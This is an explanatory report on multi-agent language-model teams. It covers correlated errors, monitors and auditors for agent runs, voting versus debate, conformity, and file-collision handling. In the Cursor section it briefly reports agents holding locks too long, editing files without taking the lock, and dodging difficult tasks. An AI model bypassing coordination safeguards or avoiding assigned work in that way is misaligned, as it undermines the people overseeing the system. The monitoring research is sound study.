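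### Conflicts that raise no alarm

Some conflicts pass every check above. For example, two changes can merge cleanly but break each other. In the earlier example of the renamed API field, suppose the second agent tests its code against a stand-in for the API that still uses the old name. The files merge and every test passes, but the program fails when it calls the real API. A designer can catch this by requiring at least one test that runs both agents' real code together, though such a test takes longer to write and run than separate tests.

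Agents can also disagree because one has an outdated belief about another's work. For example, one agent renames a field and sees no reason to mention it, so a second agent still believes the field has its old name, and no message contradicts that belief. If each agent records which version of a partner's work it relied on, a program can compare that version with the current one and send a notice when they differ. Many of these notices will be needless, since most changes do not affect most partners.

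Asking a third agent what the partner knows is a weaker check. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models understood their teammates in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. All three observers of a teammate were wrong together far more often than if their errors had been independent. This was mostly because some teammates were harder to read than others, which alone predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. With the more accurate models, copies of the same model shared more errors than this difference in difficulty predicts, by a further factor of 1.66 for Claude Opus 5.5.

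The third kind, false consensus, is the hardest to detect because the team's own evidence suggests that nothing is wrong. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### How often an agreement is wrong

Two agents might each be wrong 20% of the time on a yes/no question, such as whether the shop's terms allow a refund. If their errors are independent, then in 100 cases both are right in 64, both are wrong in 4, and they disagree in the other 32 because exactly one is wrong. They agree in 68 cases, and 4 of those agreements (5.9%) are wrong.

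Now suppose that in half the cases one agent simply repeats the other's answer. In those 50 cases they never disagree, and they are both wrong in 10. In the other 50 they behave independently, so they disagree in 16 and are both wrong in 2. Overall they disagree in 16 cases and agree in 84, of which 12, or 14.3%, are wrong. For an error rate p and a share c of repeated answers, the formulas are:

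P(disagree) = (1 − c) × 2p(1 − p)

P(both wrong) = cp + (1 − c)p²

Share of agreements that are wrong = P(both wrong) / (1 − P(disagree))

| Share of repeated answers | Cases with disagreement | Agreements that are wrong | Cases with an error that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 5.9% | 89% |
| Half | 16% | 14.3% | 57% |
| All | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Neither agent becomes less accurate between the first row and the last. The disagreement rate falls from 32% to 16%, so an operator who watched only that rate might conclude that the team had improved, although the alarm now misses far more errors.

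This can happen even when agents don't copy each other. In the formulas, c is also the correlation between the two agents' errors, so the results are the same for two models that never communicate but tend to make the same errors as for two that copy each other. A measured correlation can therefore be used as c.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to the example, in which two conventional classifiers, not language models, rated the severity of events on a computer network. One was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. The classifiers disagreed in about 14% of cases, and the paper's figures imply that about 14% of their agreements were wrong. Their methods were quite different, but they learned from the same data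 and used the same features.

Making one classifier heavier raised its accuracy by about half a percentage point, raised the error correlation from 0.584 to 0.612, and reduced disagreement from 15.3% to 13.8%. On hospital readmission records, the changes were in the same direction but tiny. The paper also reports that 90.6% of the dangerous errors, in which the system rated an event too low, occurred when the classifiers agreed. This is partly because the system took the more severe rating whenever they disagreed, which removed most of the dangerous errors from those cases.

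### Why similar models make a weak alarm

Language models make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company shared somewhat more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on legal questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Having more than two options therefore protects a team from false consensus less than it would if models picked wrong answers at random.

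Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often recent models make the same errors when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91–93% of cases. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

According to the formulas, two such models with an error rate of 8% and an error correlation of 0.56 would disagree in about 6.5% of cases, and about 5% of their agreements would be wrong. If their errors were independent, under 1% of their agreements would be wrong. Agreement between two accurate but similar models is therefore only slightly more reliable than agreement between two independent agents that are each wrong 20% of the time.

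Adding more judges helps less than the count suggests. Hossain and colleagues summarize a panel of n judges by an effective size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a ρ of 0.21, which gives an effective size of 3.5. The effective size measures how much independent information the votes contain. It does not mean that any three or four judges could replace the ten.

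Using models from different providers did not solve the problem. Pairs of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. By similar arithmetic, a small model would likely disagree with the leading model in about 35% of cases and reveal about 55% of the leading model's errors, while a second leading model would disagree in 6.5% of cases and reveal about 40%. The leading model would be right in most of its disagreements with the small model. Whether catching the extra errors is worth five times as many alarms depends on how much work it takes the team to check each one.

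The reason strong models share so many errors is unclear. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* attributes most of the pattern in Hanabi to shared difficulty, which mixing models does not remove. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each item, the correlation between leading models barely changed on their main dataset. However, they measured difficulty by how often the small models failed, and different items may be hard for large models. Either way, a designer can estimate the correlation for a particular team by running its models on a few hundred questions with known answers.

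### Predicting an error one round ahead

If agreement can be a warning, a monitor might look at how the agents reached it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested this on 152 pairs of debates. The debates in each pair addressed the same question, but one ended with a correct answer and the other with a wrong one. After each round, the monitor predicted whether each of three errors would begin in the next round: premature consensus, failure to resolve a disagreement, and failure to recover after an agent answered "unknown".

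The monitor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 40 measurements, such as the size of the majority, the number of agents that had just changed their answers, and the gap in confidence between the majority and the minority. It did not read any messages. The researchers trained it on all but one pair of debates and tested it on the remaining pair, repeating this for every pair. They compared it with a rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed, and with GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model that read the debate so far.

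In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were correct and recall is the share of errors that a warning preceded. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a higher risk to a round just before an error than to another round, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Error (precision / recall / AUROC) | Warn if agents disagree | Language-model judge | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.45 / 0.97 / 0.56 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.75 |
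| Unresolved disagreement | 0.46 / 0.96 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.70 / 0.78 |
| No recovery after "unknown" | 0.32 / 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.74 / 0.96 |

For premature consensus, the simple rule caught almost every case because it warned in about 289 of the 304 debates. The trained monitor was an improvement, warning in about 154 debates and being right in about 92 of them, but it still missed 42 of the 134 cases. The paper's introduction describes the monitors as "achieving very high recall", which fits the simple rule much better than the trained monitor.

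Simpler methods performed nearly as well as the trained monitor. A small statistical model that used only the round number, the number of different answers and whether the agents disagreed had AUROCs of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.78. For the last error, a rule that warned whenever an agent answered "unknown" had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.92. It caught more cases than the trained monitor but raised somewhat more false alarms. A designer could start with these methods and train a monitor only if false alarms are a problem.

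A larger difficulty is that the monitor's warning of premature consensus may be accurate and still be little help in telling whether the answer is wrong. The monitor predicts errors that a language model labelled without seeing the debates' outcomes, and the model found these errors about equally often in debates that ended correctly and debates that ended wrongly. This result also adds to the doubts about the earlier finding that premature consensus was far more common in failed debates. The labels are uncertain too, as two separate labelling runs agreed on premature consensus in 81% of debates, with a kappa of 0.62.

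### Auditing a run step by step

Outside debates, there may be no repeated answers to count. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do what they call online auditing, which means reading a run as it unfolds and deciding after every step whether to let it continue or raise an alarm. The auditor looks for the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed, and names the agent responsible.

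The researchers built a collection of about 2,300 runs in maths, coding and general tasks such as searching for facts. Some runs had failed naturally, and the researchers used language models to locate the decisive error in each. For others, they took a successful run, replaced one step with a faulty one, let the agents continue, and kept the run if it failed. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of run histories that differed by a single step, one ending just before the error and one just after it. A second stage of training rewarded the model for naming the right step and agent.

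On runs held out from training, the auditor placed its alarm on the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful ones. The best untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was similarly accurate on failed runs (54.0%) but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones.

The trained auditor's advantage may be smaller in practice. The held-out runs, including their artificial errors, came from the same process as the training runs. The auditor's combined score for finding the exact step was also much lower on general tasks (48.7) than on maths (77.4) or coding (78.9). On an outside benchmark, it found the right step 57.7% of the time, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. But that benchmark contains only failed runs, so it cannot test whether the low rate of false alarms would hold for a different system.

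Auditing is also expensive because the auditor rereads the whole history after every step. In a 40-step run, it reads 1 step, then 2, and so on up to 40, for a total of 820 steps unless the system can reuse earlier processing. A team could save money by auditing only before actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a refund.

This kind of auditor can find an error that every agent has accepted. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the answer was Bolton, and the manager passed that answer on. No agent objected, so a monitor that only checked for disagreements would have missed the error. But because the auditor looks for mistakes, it can miss a conflict in which neither agent has made one. In the refund case, the support agent and the policy agent each give a defensible reading of "within 30 days", so an auditor might let both steps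 pass. Comparing their recommendations would reveal the conflict.

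## Settling disputed answers by vote or debate

When agents disagree about an answer, the method that takes the least computation is a majority vote, in which each agent answers alone and the most common answer wins. In a multi-agent debate, the agents also read one another's answers and can change their own before the vote. Debate takes more computation, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it improves the final answer.

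### What a vote gains

Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right in 78.4% of cases, a gain of 8.4 points over one agent. For an odd number n of agents, each right with probability p, the formula is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

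Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. A majority of five such agents would be right 83.7% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the team grows, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. For example, the majority of three agents that are each right 40% of the time is right in only 35.2% of cases.

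Majority voting helps less when agents share errors. If three agents are each right in 70% of cases and answer independently, the majority is right in 78.4%. If they instead all give the same answer in half the cases and answer independently in the rest, the majority is right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 74.2% of cases, so voting adds 4.2 percentage points instead of 8.4.

Real losses can be larger. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model used three methods, each with different input, to classify speakers at city council meetings. The methods were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point above the best single method.

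A vote can also do worse than the team's best member. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that at least one model had given. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether an answer was correct. The best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points but needed three times as many model runs.

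Adding more voters does not fix this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when voters share causes of error, a growing panel's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a common misconception makes agents usually wrong on 8% of yes/no questions, a panel of a thousand will still get about 8% wrong.

A simple majority also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A shop that loses more from a wrong payment than from a wrong refusal could require all three agents to approve a refund. If each agent is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, this cuts wrong payments from 21.6% to 2.7% of the refunds the shop should refuse, but raises wrong refusals to 65.7% of the refunds it should pay. If the agents share an answer in half the cases, wrong payments are still 16.4%, so unanimity protects the shop much less than it would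 with independent errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold using the loss from each kind of error and a model of how errors coincide, fitted to votes from 28 language models.

### How a debate works

Most later studies test some version of the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. A program then adds the other agents' responses, or a summary if there are many, to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or, in some versions, until all the agents agree. Finally, the program takes the most common answer, though in some versions a judge chooses. Without the exchange, the procedure is just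 a vote, so a vote is the natural comparison.

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed and got a total of 225 gems. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading this, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 only after another exchange.

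The researchers ran most tests with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67.0%, a vote 69.0% and a debate 81.8%. On 100 school maths problems, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, each plus or minus about four points, so debate's lead over voting there could be due to chance. The debates also used at least twice as many model calls as the votes.

Debate also beat a single agent on factual tasks, but Du and colleagues reported no voting results for these tasks because the individual responses were hard to compare. That reason applies to biographies but not to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are easy to count.

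### Debate against repeated sampling

A program can hold a vote with a single model by sampling its answer several times and taking the most common one, a method called self-consistency. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared self-consistency with several kinds of debate on seven sets of questions, mostly using GPT-3.5.

No method was best on every dataset. With its best settings, debate in the style of Du and colleagues beat self-consistency on one medical exam (64% to 60%), lost to it on the medical part of MMLU (73% to 78%), and tied with it at 56% on 50 trick arithmetic questions. The researchers then chose each method's settings on other datasets in the same field, which is closer to what a designer with a new task has to do. On the non-medical datasets, only self-consistency and one kind of debate did better than a single agent. A later comparison,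 *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, found that five debate frameworks did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods on nine benchmarks.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) shows that debate could make a team less accurate. The researchers formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each team's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. Across three sets of questions, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Three copies of Mistral dropped from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini barely changed. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

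Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. This is partly because an agent that starts out right 80% of the time has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. But the falls in accuracy show that the changes made the answers worse overall.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

If five agents debate and then vote, their improvement over one agent could come from either step. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by counting the agents' answers both before and after the debate. These are the results for five copies of Qwen2.5-7B:

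| Test | One agent | Vote of five | Vote after two rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| School maths | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Predicting which response people prefer | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
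| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

Voting without debate did clearly better on average, but its lead came entirely from the two maths tests. On the other five, debate did as well or slightly better. Voting probably works so well in arithmetic because wrong answers rarely match, so two correct answers out of five can win. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions match much more often. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting beat the same kind of debate on five of the seven tests.

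Choi and colleagues also argue mathematically that debate alone does not raise expected accuracy. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. An agent with a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one is right 70% of the time. After each round, each agent adds one to the count for every answer it sees, including its own.

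With three such agents, the expected number of right answers in a round is 2.1. The expected new belief in the right answer is therefore:

(7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7

An agent's belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it does not change. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The result holds whenever an agent reads others that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is.

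The vote can get worse even when the average stays stable. In this example, the majority is right in 78.4% of cases before the exchange and about 78.0% after it, because all three agents have added the same answers to their counts and so tend to move towards the right or the wrong answer together. The table contains a much larger loss of this kind. In arithmetic, five agents that were each right about 81% of the time reached 99% by voting when they answered alone, but only 76% after talking.

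The proof relies on a strong assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasoning that comes with them. It shows that hearing the same votes again doesn't help, but leaves open whether a good argument does. The evidence on whether arguments help comes from the experiments, where agents did read each other's reasoning and their average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round.

### Replications from 2026

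*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) repeated the comparison with ten agents and included a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before it answers. It compared debate with both a vote and isolated self-correction, in which each agent reviews its own answer without seeing the others'. Among the reasoning agents, debate eliminated some correct answers altogether. On one benchmark, the share of questions that at least one agent got right fell from 75% to 73% during debate and stayed at 75% under self-correction. On another, it fell from 93% to 91% during debate, even though the team's final accuracy improved.

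The reasoning model changed its answer 2.2–6.1% of the time, compared with 42–90% for older models of similar size that do not reason first. On a set of hard maths problems, debate used 1.8 times as many tokens as self-correction and 12.3 times as many as a single agent.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave voting and debate the same amount of compute. Debate did only slightly better on average, as many of its wins and losses cancelled out. In *SLMJury*, no debating group did better than its strongest member.

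*Think More or Read More?* (2026) explains why debate has trouble earning back its cost. If an agent has a fixed budget of W tokens, and q and c are costs that it pays either way, the amount left for its own reasoning is:

W − q − c for self-consistency

W − q − c − (n − 1)m for debate with n agents whose messages have m tokens each

If an agent has 8,000 tokens left after fixed overhead, reading two 1,500-token messages leaves it 5,000 to think with. If more thinking never hurts, self-consistency is at least as good as debate, unless the messages let an agent solve problems it could not have solved alone with any amount of thinking.

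These replications mostly used small or open-weight models. The leading closed models may behave differently, and they probably defer less to their peers, since larger models deferred less in the experiments below. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models also make many of the same errors, so voting among them may not help much either.

### Why agents give up correct answers

An agent may change its answer because it has read a better argument, or only because others disagree. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) isolated the effect of disagreement by having 23 open-weight models answer a question alone, then telling each one that several peers all agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked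 them to recall a fact in their own words. They mostly switched to the peers' answer.

The number of agents that disagree can also affect whether an agent keeps a correct answer. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of an agent's seven peers were allies that opposed the wrong answer. The table shows how often the agent went along with the wrong answer, by the model's parameter count.

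| Allies among seven peers | Small models (up to 4 billion) | Medium models (7–14 billion) | Large models (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, having one ally was enough for most people to resist the group's influence. But a single ally did not help the small and medium models, which mostly resisted only when the wrong answer was close to being outnumbered.

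Following a majority is a good policy when the other agents are usually right and err independently. Copies of one model do not err independently, and an agent that sees six matching answers cannot tell whether they are six separate judgements or one judgement repeated six times.

When an agent gives in to the others, the team may also lose information that the agent still has. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to a unanimous majority and found that they still represented the premise behind their original answer.

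Confidence can rise in the same way without any new evidence. In the counting model, the agent's total goes from 10 to 13 after one round and to 25 after five, so each further answer moves the agent less. But the answers after the first round come from agents that have already read each other's answers, so the agent counts the same opinions several times. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports rising confidence in wrong answers, which fits this explanation, although real models may not update in this way.

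### Remedies that researchers have tested

One common suggestion is to mix models so that agents make different mistakes. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, debate improved the accuracy of a team with one copy of each model on two of the three sets. On MMLU, the team's score rose from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Adding weaker models lowered accuracy far more than debate raised it, so a designer should compare a mixed team's result with both its first vote and the score of its best member.

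Hiding agents' answers from one another keeps the group from swaying them. The results on self-correction suggest that agents can review their work in isolation without losing correct answers, which also takes less compute than debate. Teams that debate can still store each agent's first answer, which would let an arbiter see the answers from before the agents influenced each other.

Prompts that make agents more stubborn can protect dissent. Du and colleagues found that such prompts led to longer debates and better final answers. Smit and colleagues told agents to agree with the others a set percentage of the time. At 90%, a debate between an "angel" and a "devil" went from the worst-performing method on a medical exam to the best. On trick arithmetic questions, however, more disagreement helped. The 90% setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral. A designer would therefore need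 to tune the percentage for each task and model.

An agent that resists wrong peers may also resist correct ones. *Conformity Mitigations* found that the remedies it tested share one trade-off, in which more resistance to wrong answers means less willingness to accept right ones. When Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would be rewarded only for correct answers, the agents still abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and sometimes more often. *Free-MAD* (2025) instead adds an explicit anti-conformity mode, no longer requires the team to reach consensus, and reports better accuracy in fewer rounds.

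Other remedies use the first vote to steady the debate. Choi and colleagues let an agent keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the average score of the two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from a vote with no debate. They also tested an ideal rule that no real team could use, under which any agent that found the right answer kept it. This reached more than 82%, so the potential gain from debate is large if a team can tell which answers to protect. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) proposes showing agents the last vote alongside a varied selection of messages, to draw their attention to disagreements. Given how agents respond to numbers, this might also increase the pressure on agents in the minority.

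*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) suggests two ways to improve on the martingale. One is to start with more varied answers, which raises the chance that at least one agent is right. The other is to give confident agents more weight, which raises expected accuracy if more confident agents are more often right, though it is doubtful that this holds for the confidence agents state.

Giving agents access to evidence has worked best, as the earlier comparison of team designs showed. When they get the evidence may matter too. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, agents that had reached a premature consensus were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of debates without such a consensus. A team would do better to look for evidence before its agents start to agree.

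### What debate can do that a vote cannot

Debate can reach a correct answer that no agent gave at first, which a vote on the first answers cannot do. Du and colleagues show debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group reached the right one because the agents found errors in each other's reasoning.

The same is true when agents hold different facts. Suppose four agents judge the refund from the payment date and a fifth knows when the coffee machine arrived. A vote would go four to one against the customer. If the fifth agent sends the others the delivery date, they can look it up and may change their answers for a good reason. Most of the experiments above don't test this advantage, because they give every agent the same question and no private information. Their results are therefore evidence against using debate to get more accuracy from identical agents, but much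 weaker evidence about teams whose members have seen different information.

Defenders of debate also argue that the debates researchers tested were badly designed. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) distinguishes competitive debates, in which agents must defend opposite sides, from debates that push agents towards consensus. In both, an agent can do what the format requires without finding the truth, a problem the paper calls "debate hacking". In its proposed alternative, each agent still defends an assigned answer, but is told to look for errors on either side and accept the other's valid points. Agents are also told to prefer "decisive tests" that would reverse the result, such as a counterexample or a contradiction with the specification.

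This is a sensible response to the failures above, because another agent can check a counterexample without trusting whoever found it. It also narrows the case for debate, because if the benefit comes from a test anyone can run, the team would keep much of it by running the test without the discussion.

### Choosing between a vote, a debate and an outside check

A team should first ask whether something outside the discussion can settle the dispute, such as a calculation, a test or a record. The check is worthwhile when:

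(chance that the vote is wrong) × (cost of a wrong answer) > cost of the check

If a vote is wrong 21.6% of the time and each error costs $200, the expected loss is about $43 per vote, while looking up a delivery date costs almost nothing.

If no check is available, debate makes sense when one agent has a fact or an argument that the others lack but can verify. The agents should record their answers before reading anyone else's, and one or two rounds are usually enough. The initial majority answer should stand unless an agent can name the new fact or faulty step that justifies changing it. Researchers have not tested this exact combination, but it would stop agents from switching only because they are outnumbered.

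A vote is the better choice when the agents have the same information and their answers are easy to count. The designer should first test the team on questions with known answers. If one agent is more accurate than the vote, as in the Colombian law tests, the designer should use that agent's answers instead.

None of these methods can determine what the shop meant by "within 30 days". A vote on the wording would show only which reading language models prefer.

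## Settling collisions over shared files and resources

Suppose the shop decides that the 30 days start on the day of delivery. Its refund software still counts from the payment date, so a coding agent has to change it. A second agent may be changing the same software for another reason. The shop wants both changes, but one agent's work can erase or break the other's.

A team can prevent collisions by giving each file to a single agent, or by using a lock to make agents take turns. It can also let the agents work at once and deal with collisions when the changes arrive, either by rejecting any write based on an outdated version or by merging separate copies. Or the agents can negotiate over who changes what.

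### One collision under a lock and under a version check

In the shop's code, one function decides whether to pay a refund. Agent A has to change it so that the refund period starts at delivery instead of payment, and agent B has to make it send refunds over $150 to a person. Both open version 12 of the file at 10:00. If A saves its copy at 10:10 and B saves its own at 10:12, B's copy overwrites A's. The function then has B's limit but still counts from the payment date, and nobody sees an error.

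With a lock, only the agent that holds it may edit the file. A takes the lock at 10:00, saves version 13 at 10:10 and releases it. B then opens version 13, sees the new date rule, adds its limit and saves version 14 at 10:22. Both changes are kept, but B waits ten minutes to start. If A crashes while it holds the lock, B waits forever unless the lock expires. But if the lock expires when A is merely slow, A may save its old copy after B has taken over.

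With a version check, also called optimistic concurrency control, both agents start work at 10:00. A submits its change at 10:10, and the file becomes version 13. When B submits at 10:12, the system refuses its change because B started from version 12. B has to read version 13, fit its limit into the new function and submit again. If that takes three minutes, both changes are in place by 10:15. B never sat idle, but it used more tokens than it would have by waiting for a lock, because it needed a second attempt.

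The check shows only which version an agent claims to have used. If B puts "version 13" on its old file and resubmits it, the system accepts the file, which overwrites A's change. B needs to reapply its edit to the new version instead. Neither method would detect that a separate template for customer emails still promises 30 days from payment.

Retries add up when many agents edit the same file. If 20 agents start from the same version and every rejected agent retries immediately, only one succeeds per round, so the team makes 20 + 19 + ... + 1 = 210 attempts to save 20 changes. With a working lock, the team would make only 20 attempts. A version check is therefore best when collisions are rare or when agents can quickly fit their changes into a new version.

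It also notifies B of A's change only after B has finished. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, adapts a method from computer processors, where the same problem arises when several cores keep copies of the same data. When one agent changes a document, the system marks the other agents' copies as invalid, and they fetch the new version before using it again. In simulations, this used 84–95% fewer tokens than sending the whole document to every agent at every step. The simulations contained no language models, so they measure how many tokens it takes to keep copies current, not whether agents collide less.

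### Assigning files before work starts

If only one agent may edit a file, two agents can't overwrite each other in it. The difficulty is dividing the work that way. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* describes a planner that takes a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces it relies on. Two tasks conflict if their lists of files overlap:

σ(w₁) ∩ σ(w₂) ≠ ∅

Here σ(w) is the set of files that task w will change. The planner puts conflicting tasks in different batches. It also orders the merges so that interface changes go in before the code that depends on them. If the file lists are accurate and the agents stick to them, no two agents edit the same file at the same time. Agents A and B would work one after the other, as they would with a lock.

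The paper tests this on a case where the agents edit different files but their code still clashes. One agent changes an invoice field from dollars to cents while another writes code that adds up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program worked in none of 15 runs without coordination and in all 15 with the planner. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, it worked in three of five runs with the planner. A warning that a teammate might be editing the file didn't help any of the models.

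However, that warning was deliberately vague, while the planner told the second agent exactly how the field was changing. A precise warning might have worked just as well, so the result supports giving agents specific information more than it supports planning in advance. The planner's developer also designed the test.

None of five agents edited a file that the planner had told it to leave alone. A harder problem is that an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a file outside its list. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes giving agents enforceable claims to parts of the code. The claims can change as the work does, but the paper leaves a larger test of the approach for later.

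### Cursor's locks, version checks and integrator

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has tried most of these methods with far larger teams. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a first version in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Some held the lock too long or did not release it, others failed while holding it, and some edited the file without taking the lock.

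Judging by those figures, the agents used the lock badly. If an agent holds the lock for a fraction f of the time each task takes, the whole team can work no faster than 1/f agents. If the lock was the only bottleneck, a throughput of two or three agents means that each agent held it for roughly a third to a half of each task, even though claiming a task in a shared file should take seconds.

Cursor then replaced the lock with version checks, which were simpler and more robust. But the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy. That seems plausible, since version checks can stop agents from overwriting each other but don't give any of them a reason to take on the hardest tasks.

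The next design separated planners from workers. In the final version, which Lin describes in the February post *Towards self-driving codebases*, a planner owns the whole request and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports back to the planner that requested it. Workers never talk to each other. Hundreds of them worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines. Lin told Simon Willison in an interview that most of their changes caused no merge conflicts because the system had divided the work well.

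Cursor originally added an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts before changes went in. Hundreds of workers had to send their changes through this one agent, which became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. The system later peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each change. If one in 20 changes had conflicted and the integrator had handled only those, it would have had 72 seconds for each.

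Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be fully correct. Under the strict rule, one small error could halt the system as many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other's work. Lin reports that the looser rule produced a small, steady error rate, and suggests a final clean-up before release. The looser rule may suit an experimental browser that Cursor never meant for others to use, but it is riskier for code that pays refunds.

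### How Cursor's later swarm handled merges

In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. By July, Lin reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that they were bad at it and usually either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. In the new system, a neutral agent resolves the conflict. Unlike the old integrator, it acts only when changes collide, so other work can continue. The post doesn't explain why Lin's view changed, but the workload had grown, and the version control system Cursor had built for itself peaked at about 1,000 changes per second.

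Other measures deal with the disagreements behind the collisions. Two planners might unknowingly build the same thing in different ways, so Cursor's prompts now require planners to make sure the same question isn't decided in two branches of the work. Planners may also know about each other and keep reversing each other's edits. Merging the files can't settle that, so the agents record decisions in shared design documents, and the compiler checks the code's references to those documents. If two documents contradict each other, a "reconciler" merges them.

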